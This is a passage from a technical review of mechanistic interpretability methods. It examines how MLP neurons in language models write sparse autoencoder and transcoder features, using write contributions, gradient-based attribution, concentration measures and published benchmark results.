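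The removal test doesn't establish Droste and colleagues' conclusion that many target features depend jointly on the earlier stream feature and the MLP-output feature. Removing an MLP-output feature u of strength z_u lowers the target's score, before any threshold, by exactly z_u (e_t · d_u), regardless of the rest of the stream. Here e_t is the target's encoder direction and d_u is u's decoder direction. Cosine similarity may fail simply because it compares two decoder directions, while the SAE measures the target along its encoder direction, and because it ignores how active u is. Comparing the observed effects with z_u (e_t · d_u) would show how many of the misses these two problems explain.

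The threshold for a strong effect is also lower than it sounds if the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula implies. A feature active at strength 10 on 1% of tokens has a standard deviation of about 1, so losing a fifth of its activation counts as a strong effect. The percentages also count triples, and the same MLP-output feature and target can appear in many of them. These points affect the exact error rates, but there is little reason to rely on decoder cosines when the activations are available.

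### Dividing the layer's write among its neurons

The same dot product works for single neurons. Before its threshold, an SAE computes a score for feature i:

p_i = e_i · x_next + b_i

The stream after the layer is x_next = x_mid + Σ_j a_j w_j + b_out, where b_out is the MLP's output bias, if it has one. Substituting this gives

p_i = Σ_j a_j (e_i · w_j) + e_i · x_mid + e_i · b_out + b_i

Each term in the sum is one neuron's write contribution:

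c_ij = a_j (e_i · w_j)

The contributions add up exactly to the MLP's part of the score on that token, apart from the bias. Computing them takes one run of the model and no gradients. Because neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, silencing a neuron in this layer lowers the score by exactly c_ij and leaves the other terms in the score unchanged.

The term e_i · x_mid includes contributions from the embedding, this layer's attention heads and all earlier layers. We can split it in the same way to get the direct contributions of earlier neurons. The biases are the same for every token, so they can't explain why a feature is active on one token and not another. Some SAEs subtract a fixed vector from the stream before encoding it, which adds one more constant.

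In models that normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, such as Gemma 2, we replace w_j with γ ⊙ w_j / r_m, where γ is the learned scale of this normalisation and r_m is the root mean square of the MLP's output on that token. The formula then no longer gives the exact effect of silencing a neuron.

A JumpReLU SAE keeps the score p_i as the activation if it exceeds a fixed threshold θ_i and otherwise sets the activation to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest scores, so the effective threshold changes from token to token. In a TopK SAE, a neuron can therefore turn off a feature without lowering its score, by raising the scores of other features.

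### Encoder direction or decoder direction

The write contribution explains the SAE's score, so it uses the encoder direction. To explain what a later head may receive, we use the decoder direction instead and compute a_j (d_i · w_j).

The two rankings can differ greatly. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and e_1 = (1, −0.75). A neuron with output weights (0.6, 0.8) writes only the second feature. Its dot product with e_1 is 0, but its dot product with d_1 is 0.6, so a ranking by decoder direction would wrongly list it as a writer of the first feature.

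A neuron with output weights (0, −1) shows the opposite problem. Its dot product with e_1 is 0.75, so it raises the first feature's measured activation, but its dot product with d_1 is 0, so it adds nothing along d_1. A head that reads only along d_1 would receive nothing from this neuron, even though the neuron may have turned the SAE's feature on. For a claim about keys and values, it is therefore safest to compute both rankings and look closely at any neuron that ranks high in only one.

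### A worked example

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2.0, and nothing outside the MLP adds to its score. Neurons A, B and C have large activations or large weights along e_i, and twenty other neurons each add 0.1 to the score.

| Neuron | Activation a_j | Alignment e_i · w_j | Write contribution | Score without it | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 | 1.4 | off |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | 2.5 | on |
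| C | 5 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 4.9 | on, stronger |
| All twenty small neurons | | | +2.0 | 1.4 | off |

The total is 3.4, so the feature is active. Removing A turns it off. Removing any one of the twenty small neurons leaves the total at 3.3, but removing all of them has the same effect as removing A.

Ranking the neurons by the product of weight alignment and activation puts A first. Ranking by alignment alone would put B first, because B can write the most of the feature per unit of activation, but B was barely active on this token. Ranking by activation alone would put C first, even though C reduces the feature.

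The two largest contributions by absolute size come from A and C. Keeping only these two neurons would give a score of 0.5, and the feature would be off. Positive and negative contributions therefore belong in separate lists. Percentages of the total are also misleading when some contributions are negative. A, B and the small neurons together account for 144% of the score, and C for −44%.

The effect of removing A depends on the parts of the score that come from outside the MLP and on the value that replaces A's activation. If earlier layers had contributed 1.0, the score without A would be 2.4 and the feature would stay on. If A's average activation on ordinary text is 3, replacing 4 with 3 lowers the score only to 2.9, and the feature again stays on. So although setting A to zero turns the feature off, A's above-average activation on this token did not turn it on.

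### Whether a neuron contributes consistently

A ranking of neurons for one token may not hold for others. One remedy is to average each neuron's contribution over many tokens on which the feature is active, then subtract its average over tokens on which the feature is inactive. The subtraction removes neurons that add roughly the same amount on every token and so act like a bias. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such neurons when tracing the causes of a model's answers in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and excluded 12 by hand because they appeared for every dataset and at many token positions.

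Averages can be misleading for gated neurons, because their activations can be negative. Arora and colleagues describe neuron 11158 in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, which activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. If such a neuron adds to a feature on one kind of text and subtracts from it on another, its average contribution may be close to zero. Averaging the two cases separately avoids this.

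An average also hides how a neuron's contributions vary. One that adds 0.5 on every token has the same mean as one that adds 50 on 1% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, set out to find neurons that contribute consistently across a whole kind of input, such as programming problems. They start from the same sum, Σ_j a_j w_j, but take each neuron's dot product with the direction of the MLP's own output:

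v_j = a_j (w_j · û), with û = m / ‖m‖

These numbers add up to the length of the output. Each measures how much a neuron contributes in the direction of the layer's total output, which is usually a mixture of many features. A neuron that writes one feature at right angles to the total output gets a score of zero. Replacing û with e_i would adapt the method to a chosen feature, but Wang and colleagues did not test this version.

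They then score each neuron by a cautious estimate of its mean. When there are many tokens, this is approximately

score_j = mean(v_j) − 1.64 s_j / √n

where s_j is the standard deviation of v_j over n tokens. Neurons with a negative mean score zero.

The subtraction penalises uncertainty about the mean rather than inconsistency. For the programming problems in the main experiment, n was 98,560, so the penalty is only about 0.5% of a neuron's standard deviation. The neuron that adds 50 on 1% of tokens would score 0.47, barely below the perfectly steady neuron's 0.5. A better measure of whether a neuron writes a feature regularly is the share of the feature's active tokens on which the neuron's contribution exceeds some fixed amount.

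The experiments do show that high-scoring neurons matter. Wang and colleagues silenced the five highest-scoring MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.3% on MBPP+, the programming test they had used to score the neurons, and from 83.5% to zero on HumanEval+, another programming test. General knowledge and maths scores barely changed. Because accuracy fell to exactly zero on one programming test but only slightly on the other, the model may have stopped producing answers in the expected format rather than lost the ability to program.

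Ranking by the plain mean gave nearly the same result, 75.1% and zero. The penalty seemed to help more in OLMo-3.1-32B. Wang and colleagues silenced the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer, excluding those that also scored high on ordinary text. Accuracy on the maths problems used for scoring fell from 86.4% to 56.8% when they ranked neurons by their penalised score, and to 74.0% when they ranked by the plain mean. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation, which rewards consistency much more strongly, worked poorly. In Qwen3-4B, silencing the neurons it selected did not reduce accuracy on HumanEval+, perhaps because a small but very steady contribution doesn't matter much.

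The scoring added 0.63 times the computation needed to run the model, while the gradient-based methods in the comparison added about 144 times. Scoring neurons for a single feature would take even less, since e_i is fixed and e_i · w_j needs computing only once for each neuron.

### Neurons that act through later layers

A neuron can be essential to a feature without writing any of it. If a neuron in layer 3 activates neuron A in layer 8, and A writes the feature, the layer 3 neuron's write contribution may be zero. Droste and colleagues found signs that such dependence is common. They removed features from the stream before the MLP and measured how features of the MLP's output changed. In 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of removed and output features, the output feature changed by at least two standard deviations. The median change was 40.6 standard deviations, about the change from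 completely turning off a feature that is active on one token in 1,650. The pairs were selected for being strongly related, so the percentage would be lower for random pairs.

The most direct way to measure a neuron's total effect is to silence it and run the rest of the model again. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all, which is too many to test individually on every text. Gradient times activation is a quick approximation:

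a_j (∂p_i / ∂a_j)

One backward pass through the model gives this number for every neuron. When no other layer lies between the neuron and the feature, the derivative is e_i · w_j, and the formula gives the write contribution. Otherwise, the formula also includes linear approximations of the paths through later layers.

Gradient times activation can be a badly wrong estimate of how much silencing a neuron would lower a feature's score. Suppose an early neuron has activation a = 3, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 2) and adds the result to the score. The later neuron's activation is 1, so silencing the early neuron lowers the score by 1. The derivative of the score with respect to a is 1 at a = 3, so gradient times activation estimates a drop of 3.

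Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline value a′ to the actual value:

(a_j − a′_j) ∫₀¹ (∂p_i / ∂a_j at a′_j + α (a_j − a′_j)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the derivative is 0 for the first two-thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. The result is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a few steps, each needing a backward pass. Ten equal steps would give 1.2 here.

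Relevance patching, or RelP, modifies the backward pass instead. It holds the normalisation factors, the attention weights, and the sigmoid inside SiLU constant at their values on the current text. The rest of the model is then linear except in gated MLPs, where the gate and up projections multiply each other. If both depend on the same input, multiplying that input by the gradient counts their product twice. For the gated neuron in the earlier example, this gives −5.3, although the activation was −2.6. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. With this correction, the contributions in a model without biases add up to the score being explained.

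RelP's attributions can add up to the correct total and still mispredict the effect of silencing a neuron. In the ReLU example, RelP would give the early neuron 3 and the later neuron's bias −2. These add up to the correct total of 1, but silencing the early neuron has an effect of only 1, not 3. Tests in real models are therefore needed to show whether RelP is useful.

*RelP* (2025) compared its scores with activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a different text and runs the model again. On 100 prompts in each of eight models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, RelP matched the patching results more closely than ordinary gradients did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. The comparison used whole MLP outputs, so it doesn't show how well RelP ranks individual neurons.

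Arora and colleagues applied RelP to neurons. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k as a circuit and set all the others to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured M, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms:

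faithfulness = (M with only the circuit intact − M with everything averaged) / (M of the full model − M with everything averaged)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness is the same ratio, measured when the researchers replace the circuit's activations with their averages and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Its ideal value is 0.

Circuits made of neuron activations, the numbers a_j before the output matrix, were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on individual neurons but not on the output's coordinates. A neuron's output weights spread its effect over all 4,096 coordinates, so describing that effect can take thousands of them. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results.

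Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This total counts a neuron once for each token position, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when the researchers had no matching pairs of sentences and measured each activation against zero.

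RelP's advantage seems to be greatest for small units. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, its average error for Llama 3.1 was 0.08. A simpler method that uses ordinary gradients also had an error of 0.08, and the best version of integrated gradients had an error of 0.10.

Arora and colleagues applied indirect attribution to a more complicated task, asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons. From these, the researchers chose 23 by hand that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions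 show that the neurons affect the answer, but the six groups don't describe the whole circuit because the researchers selected their neurons by hand.

All these circuits explain a model's output. To find the neurons that write a feature, we would instead explain the feature's score p_i at the token and layer where the SAE measures it. The score is a better choice than the activation after the threshold, because that activation's gradient is zero when the feature is off.

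Separating direct from indirect effects also helps. Arora and colleagues do this for pairs of neurons by blocking the gradient at every MLP between them, which leaves only the paths through the stream and the frozen attention heads. Without the block, the result also includes paths through other neurons. Blocking the gradient gave more faithful circuits, which reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons.

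Like direct feature attribution, RelP freezes the attention weights, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing where a head attends, even if this is the neuron's main effect on p_i. Researchers can check the scores of the highest-ranked neurons by silencing those neurons and letting the model recompute its attention. They can do the same with a random sample of low-ranked neurons to look for ones the ranking missed.

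## Is a feature written by one neuron or by many?

One neuron may contribute far more to writing a feature than any other, or thousands may contribute similar amounts, in which case naming the top five explains very little.

### Measuring concentration

Let c_1, c_2 and so on be the neurons' contributions to a feature's score on one token, sorted from largest to smallest, and let T be their sum. Three simple measures describe how concentrated they are:

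top-k share = (c_1 + … + c_k) / T

N90 = the smallest k whose top-k share is at least 90%

participation ratio = (Σ_j c_j)² / Σ_j c_j²

The participation ratio is 1 if a single neuron writes the whole feature and n if n neurons contribute equally, so it works as an effective number of neurons.

All three measures go wrong when contributions cancel. In the previous section's example, neuron A added 2.0 to the score, B added 0.9, C subtracted 1.5, and twenty other neurons added 0.1 each, for a total of 3.4.

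| Measure | All contributions, with signs | Positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top neuron | 59% | 41% |
| N90 | 4 | 18 |
| Participation ratio | 1.6 | 4.8 |

With signs included, four neurons seem to be enough, but only because C cancels most of what the small neurons add. If the cancellation were almost complete, T would be close to zero, the top-k share could far exceed 100%, and the participation ratio could fall below 1.

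Strong cancellation also occurs in trained networks. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained a narrower MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, then examined how the copy reproduced the output of an original neuron that activates on opening parentheses. They measured how well the copy's output along that neuron's output direction separates tokens where the neuron is highly active from all other tokens. The whole copy scored +1.8. Its own parenthesis neuron contributed −6.2, which is the wrong sign, while a neuron for em dashes contributed +3.1, or 172% of the total.

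Counting only positive contributions doesn't always help. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score and 10,000 others each add or subtract 0.0005 at random. The small contributions nearly cancel, so the one neuron writes almost the whole feature, yet the positive contributions alone give an N90 of about 4,300 and a participation ratio of 12. It is safer to sort all the neurons by the absolute size of their contributions and find the smallest k from which the remaining contributions always sum to at most 10% of T in absolute value. This usually gives 1 here, and it gives 20 in the earlier example.

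Any of these numbers needs a baseline, because few neurons are highly active on a given token and even a random direction may seem to be written by only a few of them. The fairest baseline is the same measurement for other directions on the same tokens. The result also depends on whether we average over tokens before or after computing the participation ratio. If ten neurons each write the feature in a different kind of text, the ratio is 1 on every token but 10 for the average contributions.

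### The case for many neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, it cannot give each feature its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to four unrelated kinds of text, which suggests that features share neurons. If one neuron alone wrote two features, its output would look the same for both, and later layers would need other information to tell them apart. Other neurons could supply that information, but the sharing doesn't prove that several neurons write each feature.

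Shabalin and Piotrowski's imitation experiment shows that training can produce such groups. The original layer had 10,240 neurons. In a copy of the same width, 72.6% of them had a close match, but in a copy a quarter as wide, only 6.3% did. For about 7% of the original neurons, the narrow copy had no matching neuron but still kept at least 70% of the separation between those neurons' tokens and all others. A layer with too few neurons can therefore use a group to do what one neuron did in the original. If real models represent more features than they have neurons, they may do the same.

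Estimates based on weights alone tend to overstate how many neurons write a feature. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so two random unit vectors have an average squared dot product of 1/2,560. Suppose a feature points exactly along one neuron's output weights. Its squared dot product with that neuron's direction is 1, but its squared dot products with the other 10,239 neurons' directions add up to about 4 if those directions are random. So 80% of the feature's measured overlap is with neurons that may be inactive whenever the feature is present. We need a feature's write contributions, which include the activations, to call it dense in the neuron basis.

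### Replacing the neurons with a gradient

In early 2024, researchers who considered most SAE features dense in the neuron basis tried to avoid listing neurons at all. In five case studies of models with one or two layers, they replaced the MLP with a linear approximation around a chosen token. If p(x) = e · MLP(x) is the part of a feature's score that comes from the MLP, then for inputs x close to the token's actual input x_0:

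p(x) ≈ p(x_0) + g · (x − x_0)

g = Σ_j (e · w_j) ∇a_j(x_0)

The vector g, the gradient of the score, combines the whole layer into a single direction in the MLP's input. Its dot product with the token's embedding or an attention head's output estimates how much that component raises the score. The method therefore shows what activates the neurons as a group, but not which neurons write the feature or how many do.

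One feature seemed to respond only to an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, but the gradient indicated that an unrelated Hindi character would also activate it. When the researchers ran the model on that character, the feature was active.

The approximation was inaccurate away from the chosen token. For one feature, the researchers computed the gradient on 48 examples that covered the whole range of scores. The average cosine similarity was 0.70 among gradients from the top half, but 0.11 between the two halves. A gradient from a token where the feature is active therefore does little to explain why the feature is inactive elsewhere. In another case, replacing the attention output with one from a different text changed the activation of a feature for the "'t" in words like "doesn't" by 1.1, although the gradient had suggested that attention hardly mattered to it.

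Normalisation caused a further problem. Scaling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient through the normalisation has no component along the vector. In a small model, the feature may make up much of that vector, and the gradient then loses most of the feature's direction. Treating the normalisation factor as a constant avoids this loss. It improved the estimates for some features, but for one it removed all agreement with ablation.

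### Transcoder features that copy single neurons

The best evidence that single neurons write features comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of transcoder features with the neurons of the same layer. They first split each gated neuron in two. Its activation is approximately the product g u when the gate input g is large, where u is the up input, so the gradient of the activation is

u × (gate row) + g × (up row)

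If g and u have similar sizes, this points along up + gate when u is positive and along up − gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these as two units, one for positive activations with output weights w_j and one for negative activations with output weights −w_j. The dot product of the two input directions is ‖up‖² − ‖gate‖², so they are perpendicular only if the gate and up rows have equal length. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead say that the directions are nearly perpendicular because the rows are.

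A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. Such a match would almost never occur by chance, since the best of 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08. But the match is far from exact, because a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of the squared length unexplained.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows, for some of these transcoders, the share of all feature activations that comes from neuron features.

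| Model | First half of layers, cosine above 0.7 | Second half, cosine above 0.7 | Layer two-thirds through, cosine above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% | 38.0% |

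The paper's claim that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers holds for most transcoders in the last column, which covers one layer and uses the looser threshold. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the layers, the claim holds for 7 of the 13 transcoders. Neuron features are not always rare in early layers, where they account for 42% of activations in Qwen 3 8B. They make up a much smaller share of the dictionary, for example 7.2% in the second half of Gemma 3 4B, but they activate over ten times as often as other features.

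The higher threshold seems better. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.8 to some neuron and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher when the encoder cosine was above 0.7, and about 0.66 when it was between 0.5 and 0.7, though only 15 features fell in that range. A match between output directions is therefore not enough to show that a neuron and a feature respond to the same thing.

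Neuron features are also among the features that matter most for the model's predictions. Attribution graphs trace a prediction back through the features that influenced it. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the features in these graphs for eight of nine transcoders. In the first third, they made up at most 33%. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour.

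### Do the other features describe the layer?

Many transcoder features don't match any single neuron. They could be groups of neurons that work together, or they could be by-products of training the transcoder. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The transcoder's is a sum over its active features:

J_transcoder = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ

They measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's own Jacobian, treating each matrix as one long vector. For Gemma 3 4B at layer 22, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features.

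This test can score a group of neurons as highly as a single neuron. Suppose three neurons are active, with perpendicular inputs and outputs of equal size, so that the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of three equal terms. A feature that copies one neuron has a similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, and so does a feature whose encoder and decoder are both equal mixtures of all three. The low score therefore suggests that most non-neuron features are not groups of this simple kind. But a similarity of 0.3 is also low, since even with the best scaling, the transcoder would account for only 9% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. The test also covers only small changes to the input, and a feature could still match the effect of a large one.

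Another way to look for arbitrary features is to train the transcoder twice from different random starting weights and see which features appear both times. For TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features had a close match in the second run, and neuron features made up 78% of all matched features. With a million features, that share fell to 48%.

In JumpReLU transcoders, by contrast, at least four in five of the repeatable features were not neuron features. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 had a match in the second run, but only 13,000 were neuron features. This contradicts the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. The Jacobian test also used JumpReLU transcoders, so features can return reliably across runs and still contribute little to the Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they can't explain these features.

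An encoder can keep part of its random starting direction after training, and this can hide a match with a neuron. In TopK transcoders, the encoders of non-neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, while those of neuron features had turned almost completely away from theirs. If an encoder's cosine with its starting direction is above 0.71, its cosine with any neuron perpendicular to that direction must be below 0.7, however well the rest of the encoder matches the neuron. In the JumpReLU transcoder, the encoders of most active features had turned substantially away from their starting directions, including those of features that matched no neuron.

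When the encoders started at neuron directions instead, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In a similar comparison, the unexplained variance in the MLP's output rose only from 19.5% to 20.9%. Very different dictionaries can therefore describe the same layer almost equally well, and the share of neuron features depends partly on where training starts. This weakens the case that non-neuron features are real, but it also means that a high share of neuron features doesn't prove that the model's own features are single neurons.

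Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLPs with only their most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLPs' output less accurately. The comparison is biased towards the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the original predictions. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B.

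### Features that need several neurons

Single neurons most clearly fail to match features on word pairs such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. For each pair, they selected the best single feature and the best single neuron, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature's text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's never did.

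Small groups of neurons detected bigrams much better than single neurons did. The average AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89 with one neuron, depending on the layer, and between 0.98 and 0.99 with eight, close to the transcoder's scores. The information is therefore spread over several of the layer's neurons. The transcoder's advantage also depends on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, its match rate was 21.7% with a training method that gives priority to the first features in the dictionary and 2.6% with the ordinary method, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

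A second case shows what such a group can look like. Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". None of the three relevant neurons in layer 22 stood for "red" alone. Neuron 5039 also activates on "transparent", neuron 7405 on other colours, and neuron 10102 on similar-sounding words such as "ted". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had features whose strongest examples were all "red", and the decoder of one of them was approximately

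0.68 w_5039 + 0.38 w_7405 + 0.15 w_10100 + 0.09 w_4137

This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone, so adding the other three neurons raises the explained share of the decoder's squared length from 53% to 72%. On this prompt, the four neurons' activations were 5.31, 8.00, 0.86 and 0.90. If we treat their output vectors as perpendicular and equally long, their contributions along the sum are in the proportions 3.6, 3.0, 0.13 and 0.08. The participation ratio is 2.1, so two neurons account for almost all of the group's contribution. Neuron 7405 contributes nearly as much as neuron 5039, despite its smaller coefficient, because it is more active.

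The example comes from one prompt and an older transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same prompt with a published transcoder, they found only neuron features for these neurons. They therefore ran a broader test of whether small sets of co-active neurons identify a feature. When a feature of an ordinary transcoder was active, the neuron with the closest weights was among the layer's 128 most active units 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among them 77% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance.

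Shabalin and Piotrowski also divided the texts that activate a neuron into clusters. A language model then had to assign a text to one of two clusters. For each cluster, it saw only texts that strongly activate the other neurons most associated with that cluster, up to four of them. It was right 76% of the time for clusters based on the other neurons' activations and 73% for clusters based on transcoder features, compared with 50% for guessing. Co-active neurons therefore help to identify which of a neuron's meanings applies. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder to build each feature from four neurons, the figure of 77% fell to 57%. They also found no link between the activation-based clusters and the transcoder's features, so it is still unclear whether these sets of neurons write features together.

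Arithmetic is an example of why removing neuron features alone can be misleading. Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18 that write into a 16-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features in a published transcoder whose decoders had a retained norm above 0.4 in this subspace. Of these, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 did not. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output.

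| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 other features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

The fall to 30.6% came from removing all 87 features, not just the neuron features to which Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute it in the paper's main text. They regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training because removing those alone had no visible effect. But removing them along with the neuron features caused a further drop of 45 percentage points, so they may provide a backup that matters only when the main contribution is missing. Only ten of the 24 were active on the addition problems, and predicting their activations required all 28 neurons. Addition therefore involves both features that match single neurons and features that depend on a whole group.

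### Neurons and dictionaries on the same benchmarks

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEBench, a set of interpretability tests, to compare MLP neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with a separate condition for the ten most active neurons per token.

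| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Predicting activations from a description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a small advantage. The first row is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even a model with random weights scores close to the rest. The third row shows how well removing a few features separates two correlated properties, such as gender and profession. On this test, the SAE scores about four times as high as the neurons. Ye and colleagues warn that the test is unstable, but it would also best reveal neurons that mix several concepts.

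One annotator judged 50 features of each kind and found a recognisable meaning in 15 SAE features, 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the top-ten condition and 27 transcoder features. These results suggest that neurons can be useful units of analysis, but they don't show how many neurons write a feature. A neuron and an SAE feature could be equally easy to describe and still correspond to different things.

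Ye and colleagues found that few transcoder features correspond to single neurons. Only 3.2% of the features had a decoder cosine above 0.9 with a neuron's output weights, and 66% had no cosine above 0.3. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shabalin and Piotrowski, whose high percentages count activations, whereas Ye and colleagues counted features in the dictionary. Ye and colleagues also set a stricter threshold and tested a layer halfway through the model. They looked only for the largest positive cosine, so they missed any feature that matches a neuron's negative activations.

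### From one layer to the residual stream

Most of this evidence concerns transcoders, which model only one MLP layer. The closest result for SAEs is from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who trained two on the output of layer 22 in Gemma 3 4B. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine above 0.5 with the same neuron's output weights. Such features accounted for 19.2% of activations. A transcoder of the same size reached 19.6% even at the stricter threshold of 0.7, so neuron features seem less common in SAEs than in transcoders.

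Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study SAEs trained on the residual stream, so their results may not apply there. Every earlier layer can contribute to a feature in the stream. If one neuron in each of ten layers adds the same amount, the participation ratio is 1 in each layer but 10 overall. Comparing the feature with any single layer would then make it look more concentrated than it is. A feature that comes mostly from attention heads or the embedding has no small set of neurons that write it.

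We could use write contributions to measure directly how many neurons write a feature. For a random sample of features in a residual-stream SAE, we would compute each earlier neuron's contribution on tokens where the feature is active and subtract that neuron's average on tokens where the feature is inactive. The number of writers, for each layer and for the whole model, would be the smallest k for which the neurons outside the top k contribute no more than 10% of the total. Running the same calculation on covariance-matched random directions would show how much of the concentration is due to few neurons being active. The calculation would also be worth repeating with decoder directions.

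## How are groups of cooperating neurons found?

When many neurons write a feature, a list of their separate contributions may not show how they work together. Researchers use the word "group" for at least three things. Co-writers are neurons that add to the same direction in the residual stream. Co-active neurons, such as those in Shabalin and Piotrowski's clusters, have high activations on the same tokens, whatever they write. Interacting neurons have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, removing all of them together may do more damage than the total from removing each one alone.

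A set of neurons can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A neuron for French and a neuron for Spanish could both write a "not English" feature without ever being active together. Two neurons that are always active together could write perpendicular directions. Neurons can also write the same feature, or be active together, without interacting.

### Contributions to one layer's output add exactly

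Let v be the quantity we measure, v₋ᵢ its value after removing neuron i, and v₋ᵢⱼ its value after removing both i and j. The interaction between the two neurons is

I_ij = v − v₋ᵢ − v₋ⱼ + v₋ᵢⱼ

This equals the loss from removing i, plus the loss from removing j, minus the loss from removing both.

Now suppose v is a linear readout of the stream just after the MLP, such as the score an SAE computes before its threshold. Removing neuron i then lowers the score by its write contribution c_i, whichever other neurons are present. Removing both lowers it by c_i + c_j. The interaction is therefore

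I_ij = c_i + c_j − (c_i + c_j) = 0

The same is true of larger groups, and of ablations that replace an activation with its mean or another fixed value instead of zero.

Shapley values lead to the same conclusion. In cooperative game theory, they divide a total among the players who produced it together. To compute neuron i's Shapley value, we add the neurons one at a time, record how much v rises when neuron i joins, and average this increase over all orders. This generally takes a lot of computation, because the increase depends on which neurons joined earlier. For a linear readout the increase is always c_i, so each neuron's Shapley value is its write contribution.

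### Where interactions come from

Neurons' contributions interact only when something non-linear follows their sum. The nearest non-linearity is the feature's own threshold. In the earlier four-part example, neurons A, B and C and twenty small neurons gave a total score of 3.4, with a threshold of 2.0. The table treats the small neurons as one part and assumes a JumpReLU SAE, so the activation is the full 3.4.

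| Part | Contribution to the score | Activation lost if removed alone | Shapley value for the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.80 |
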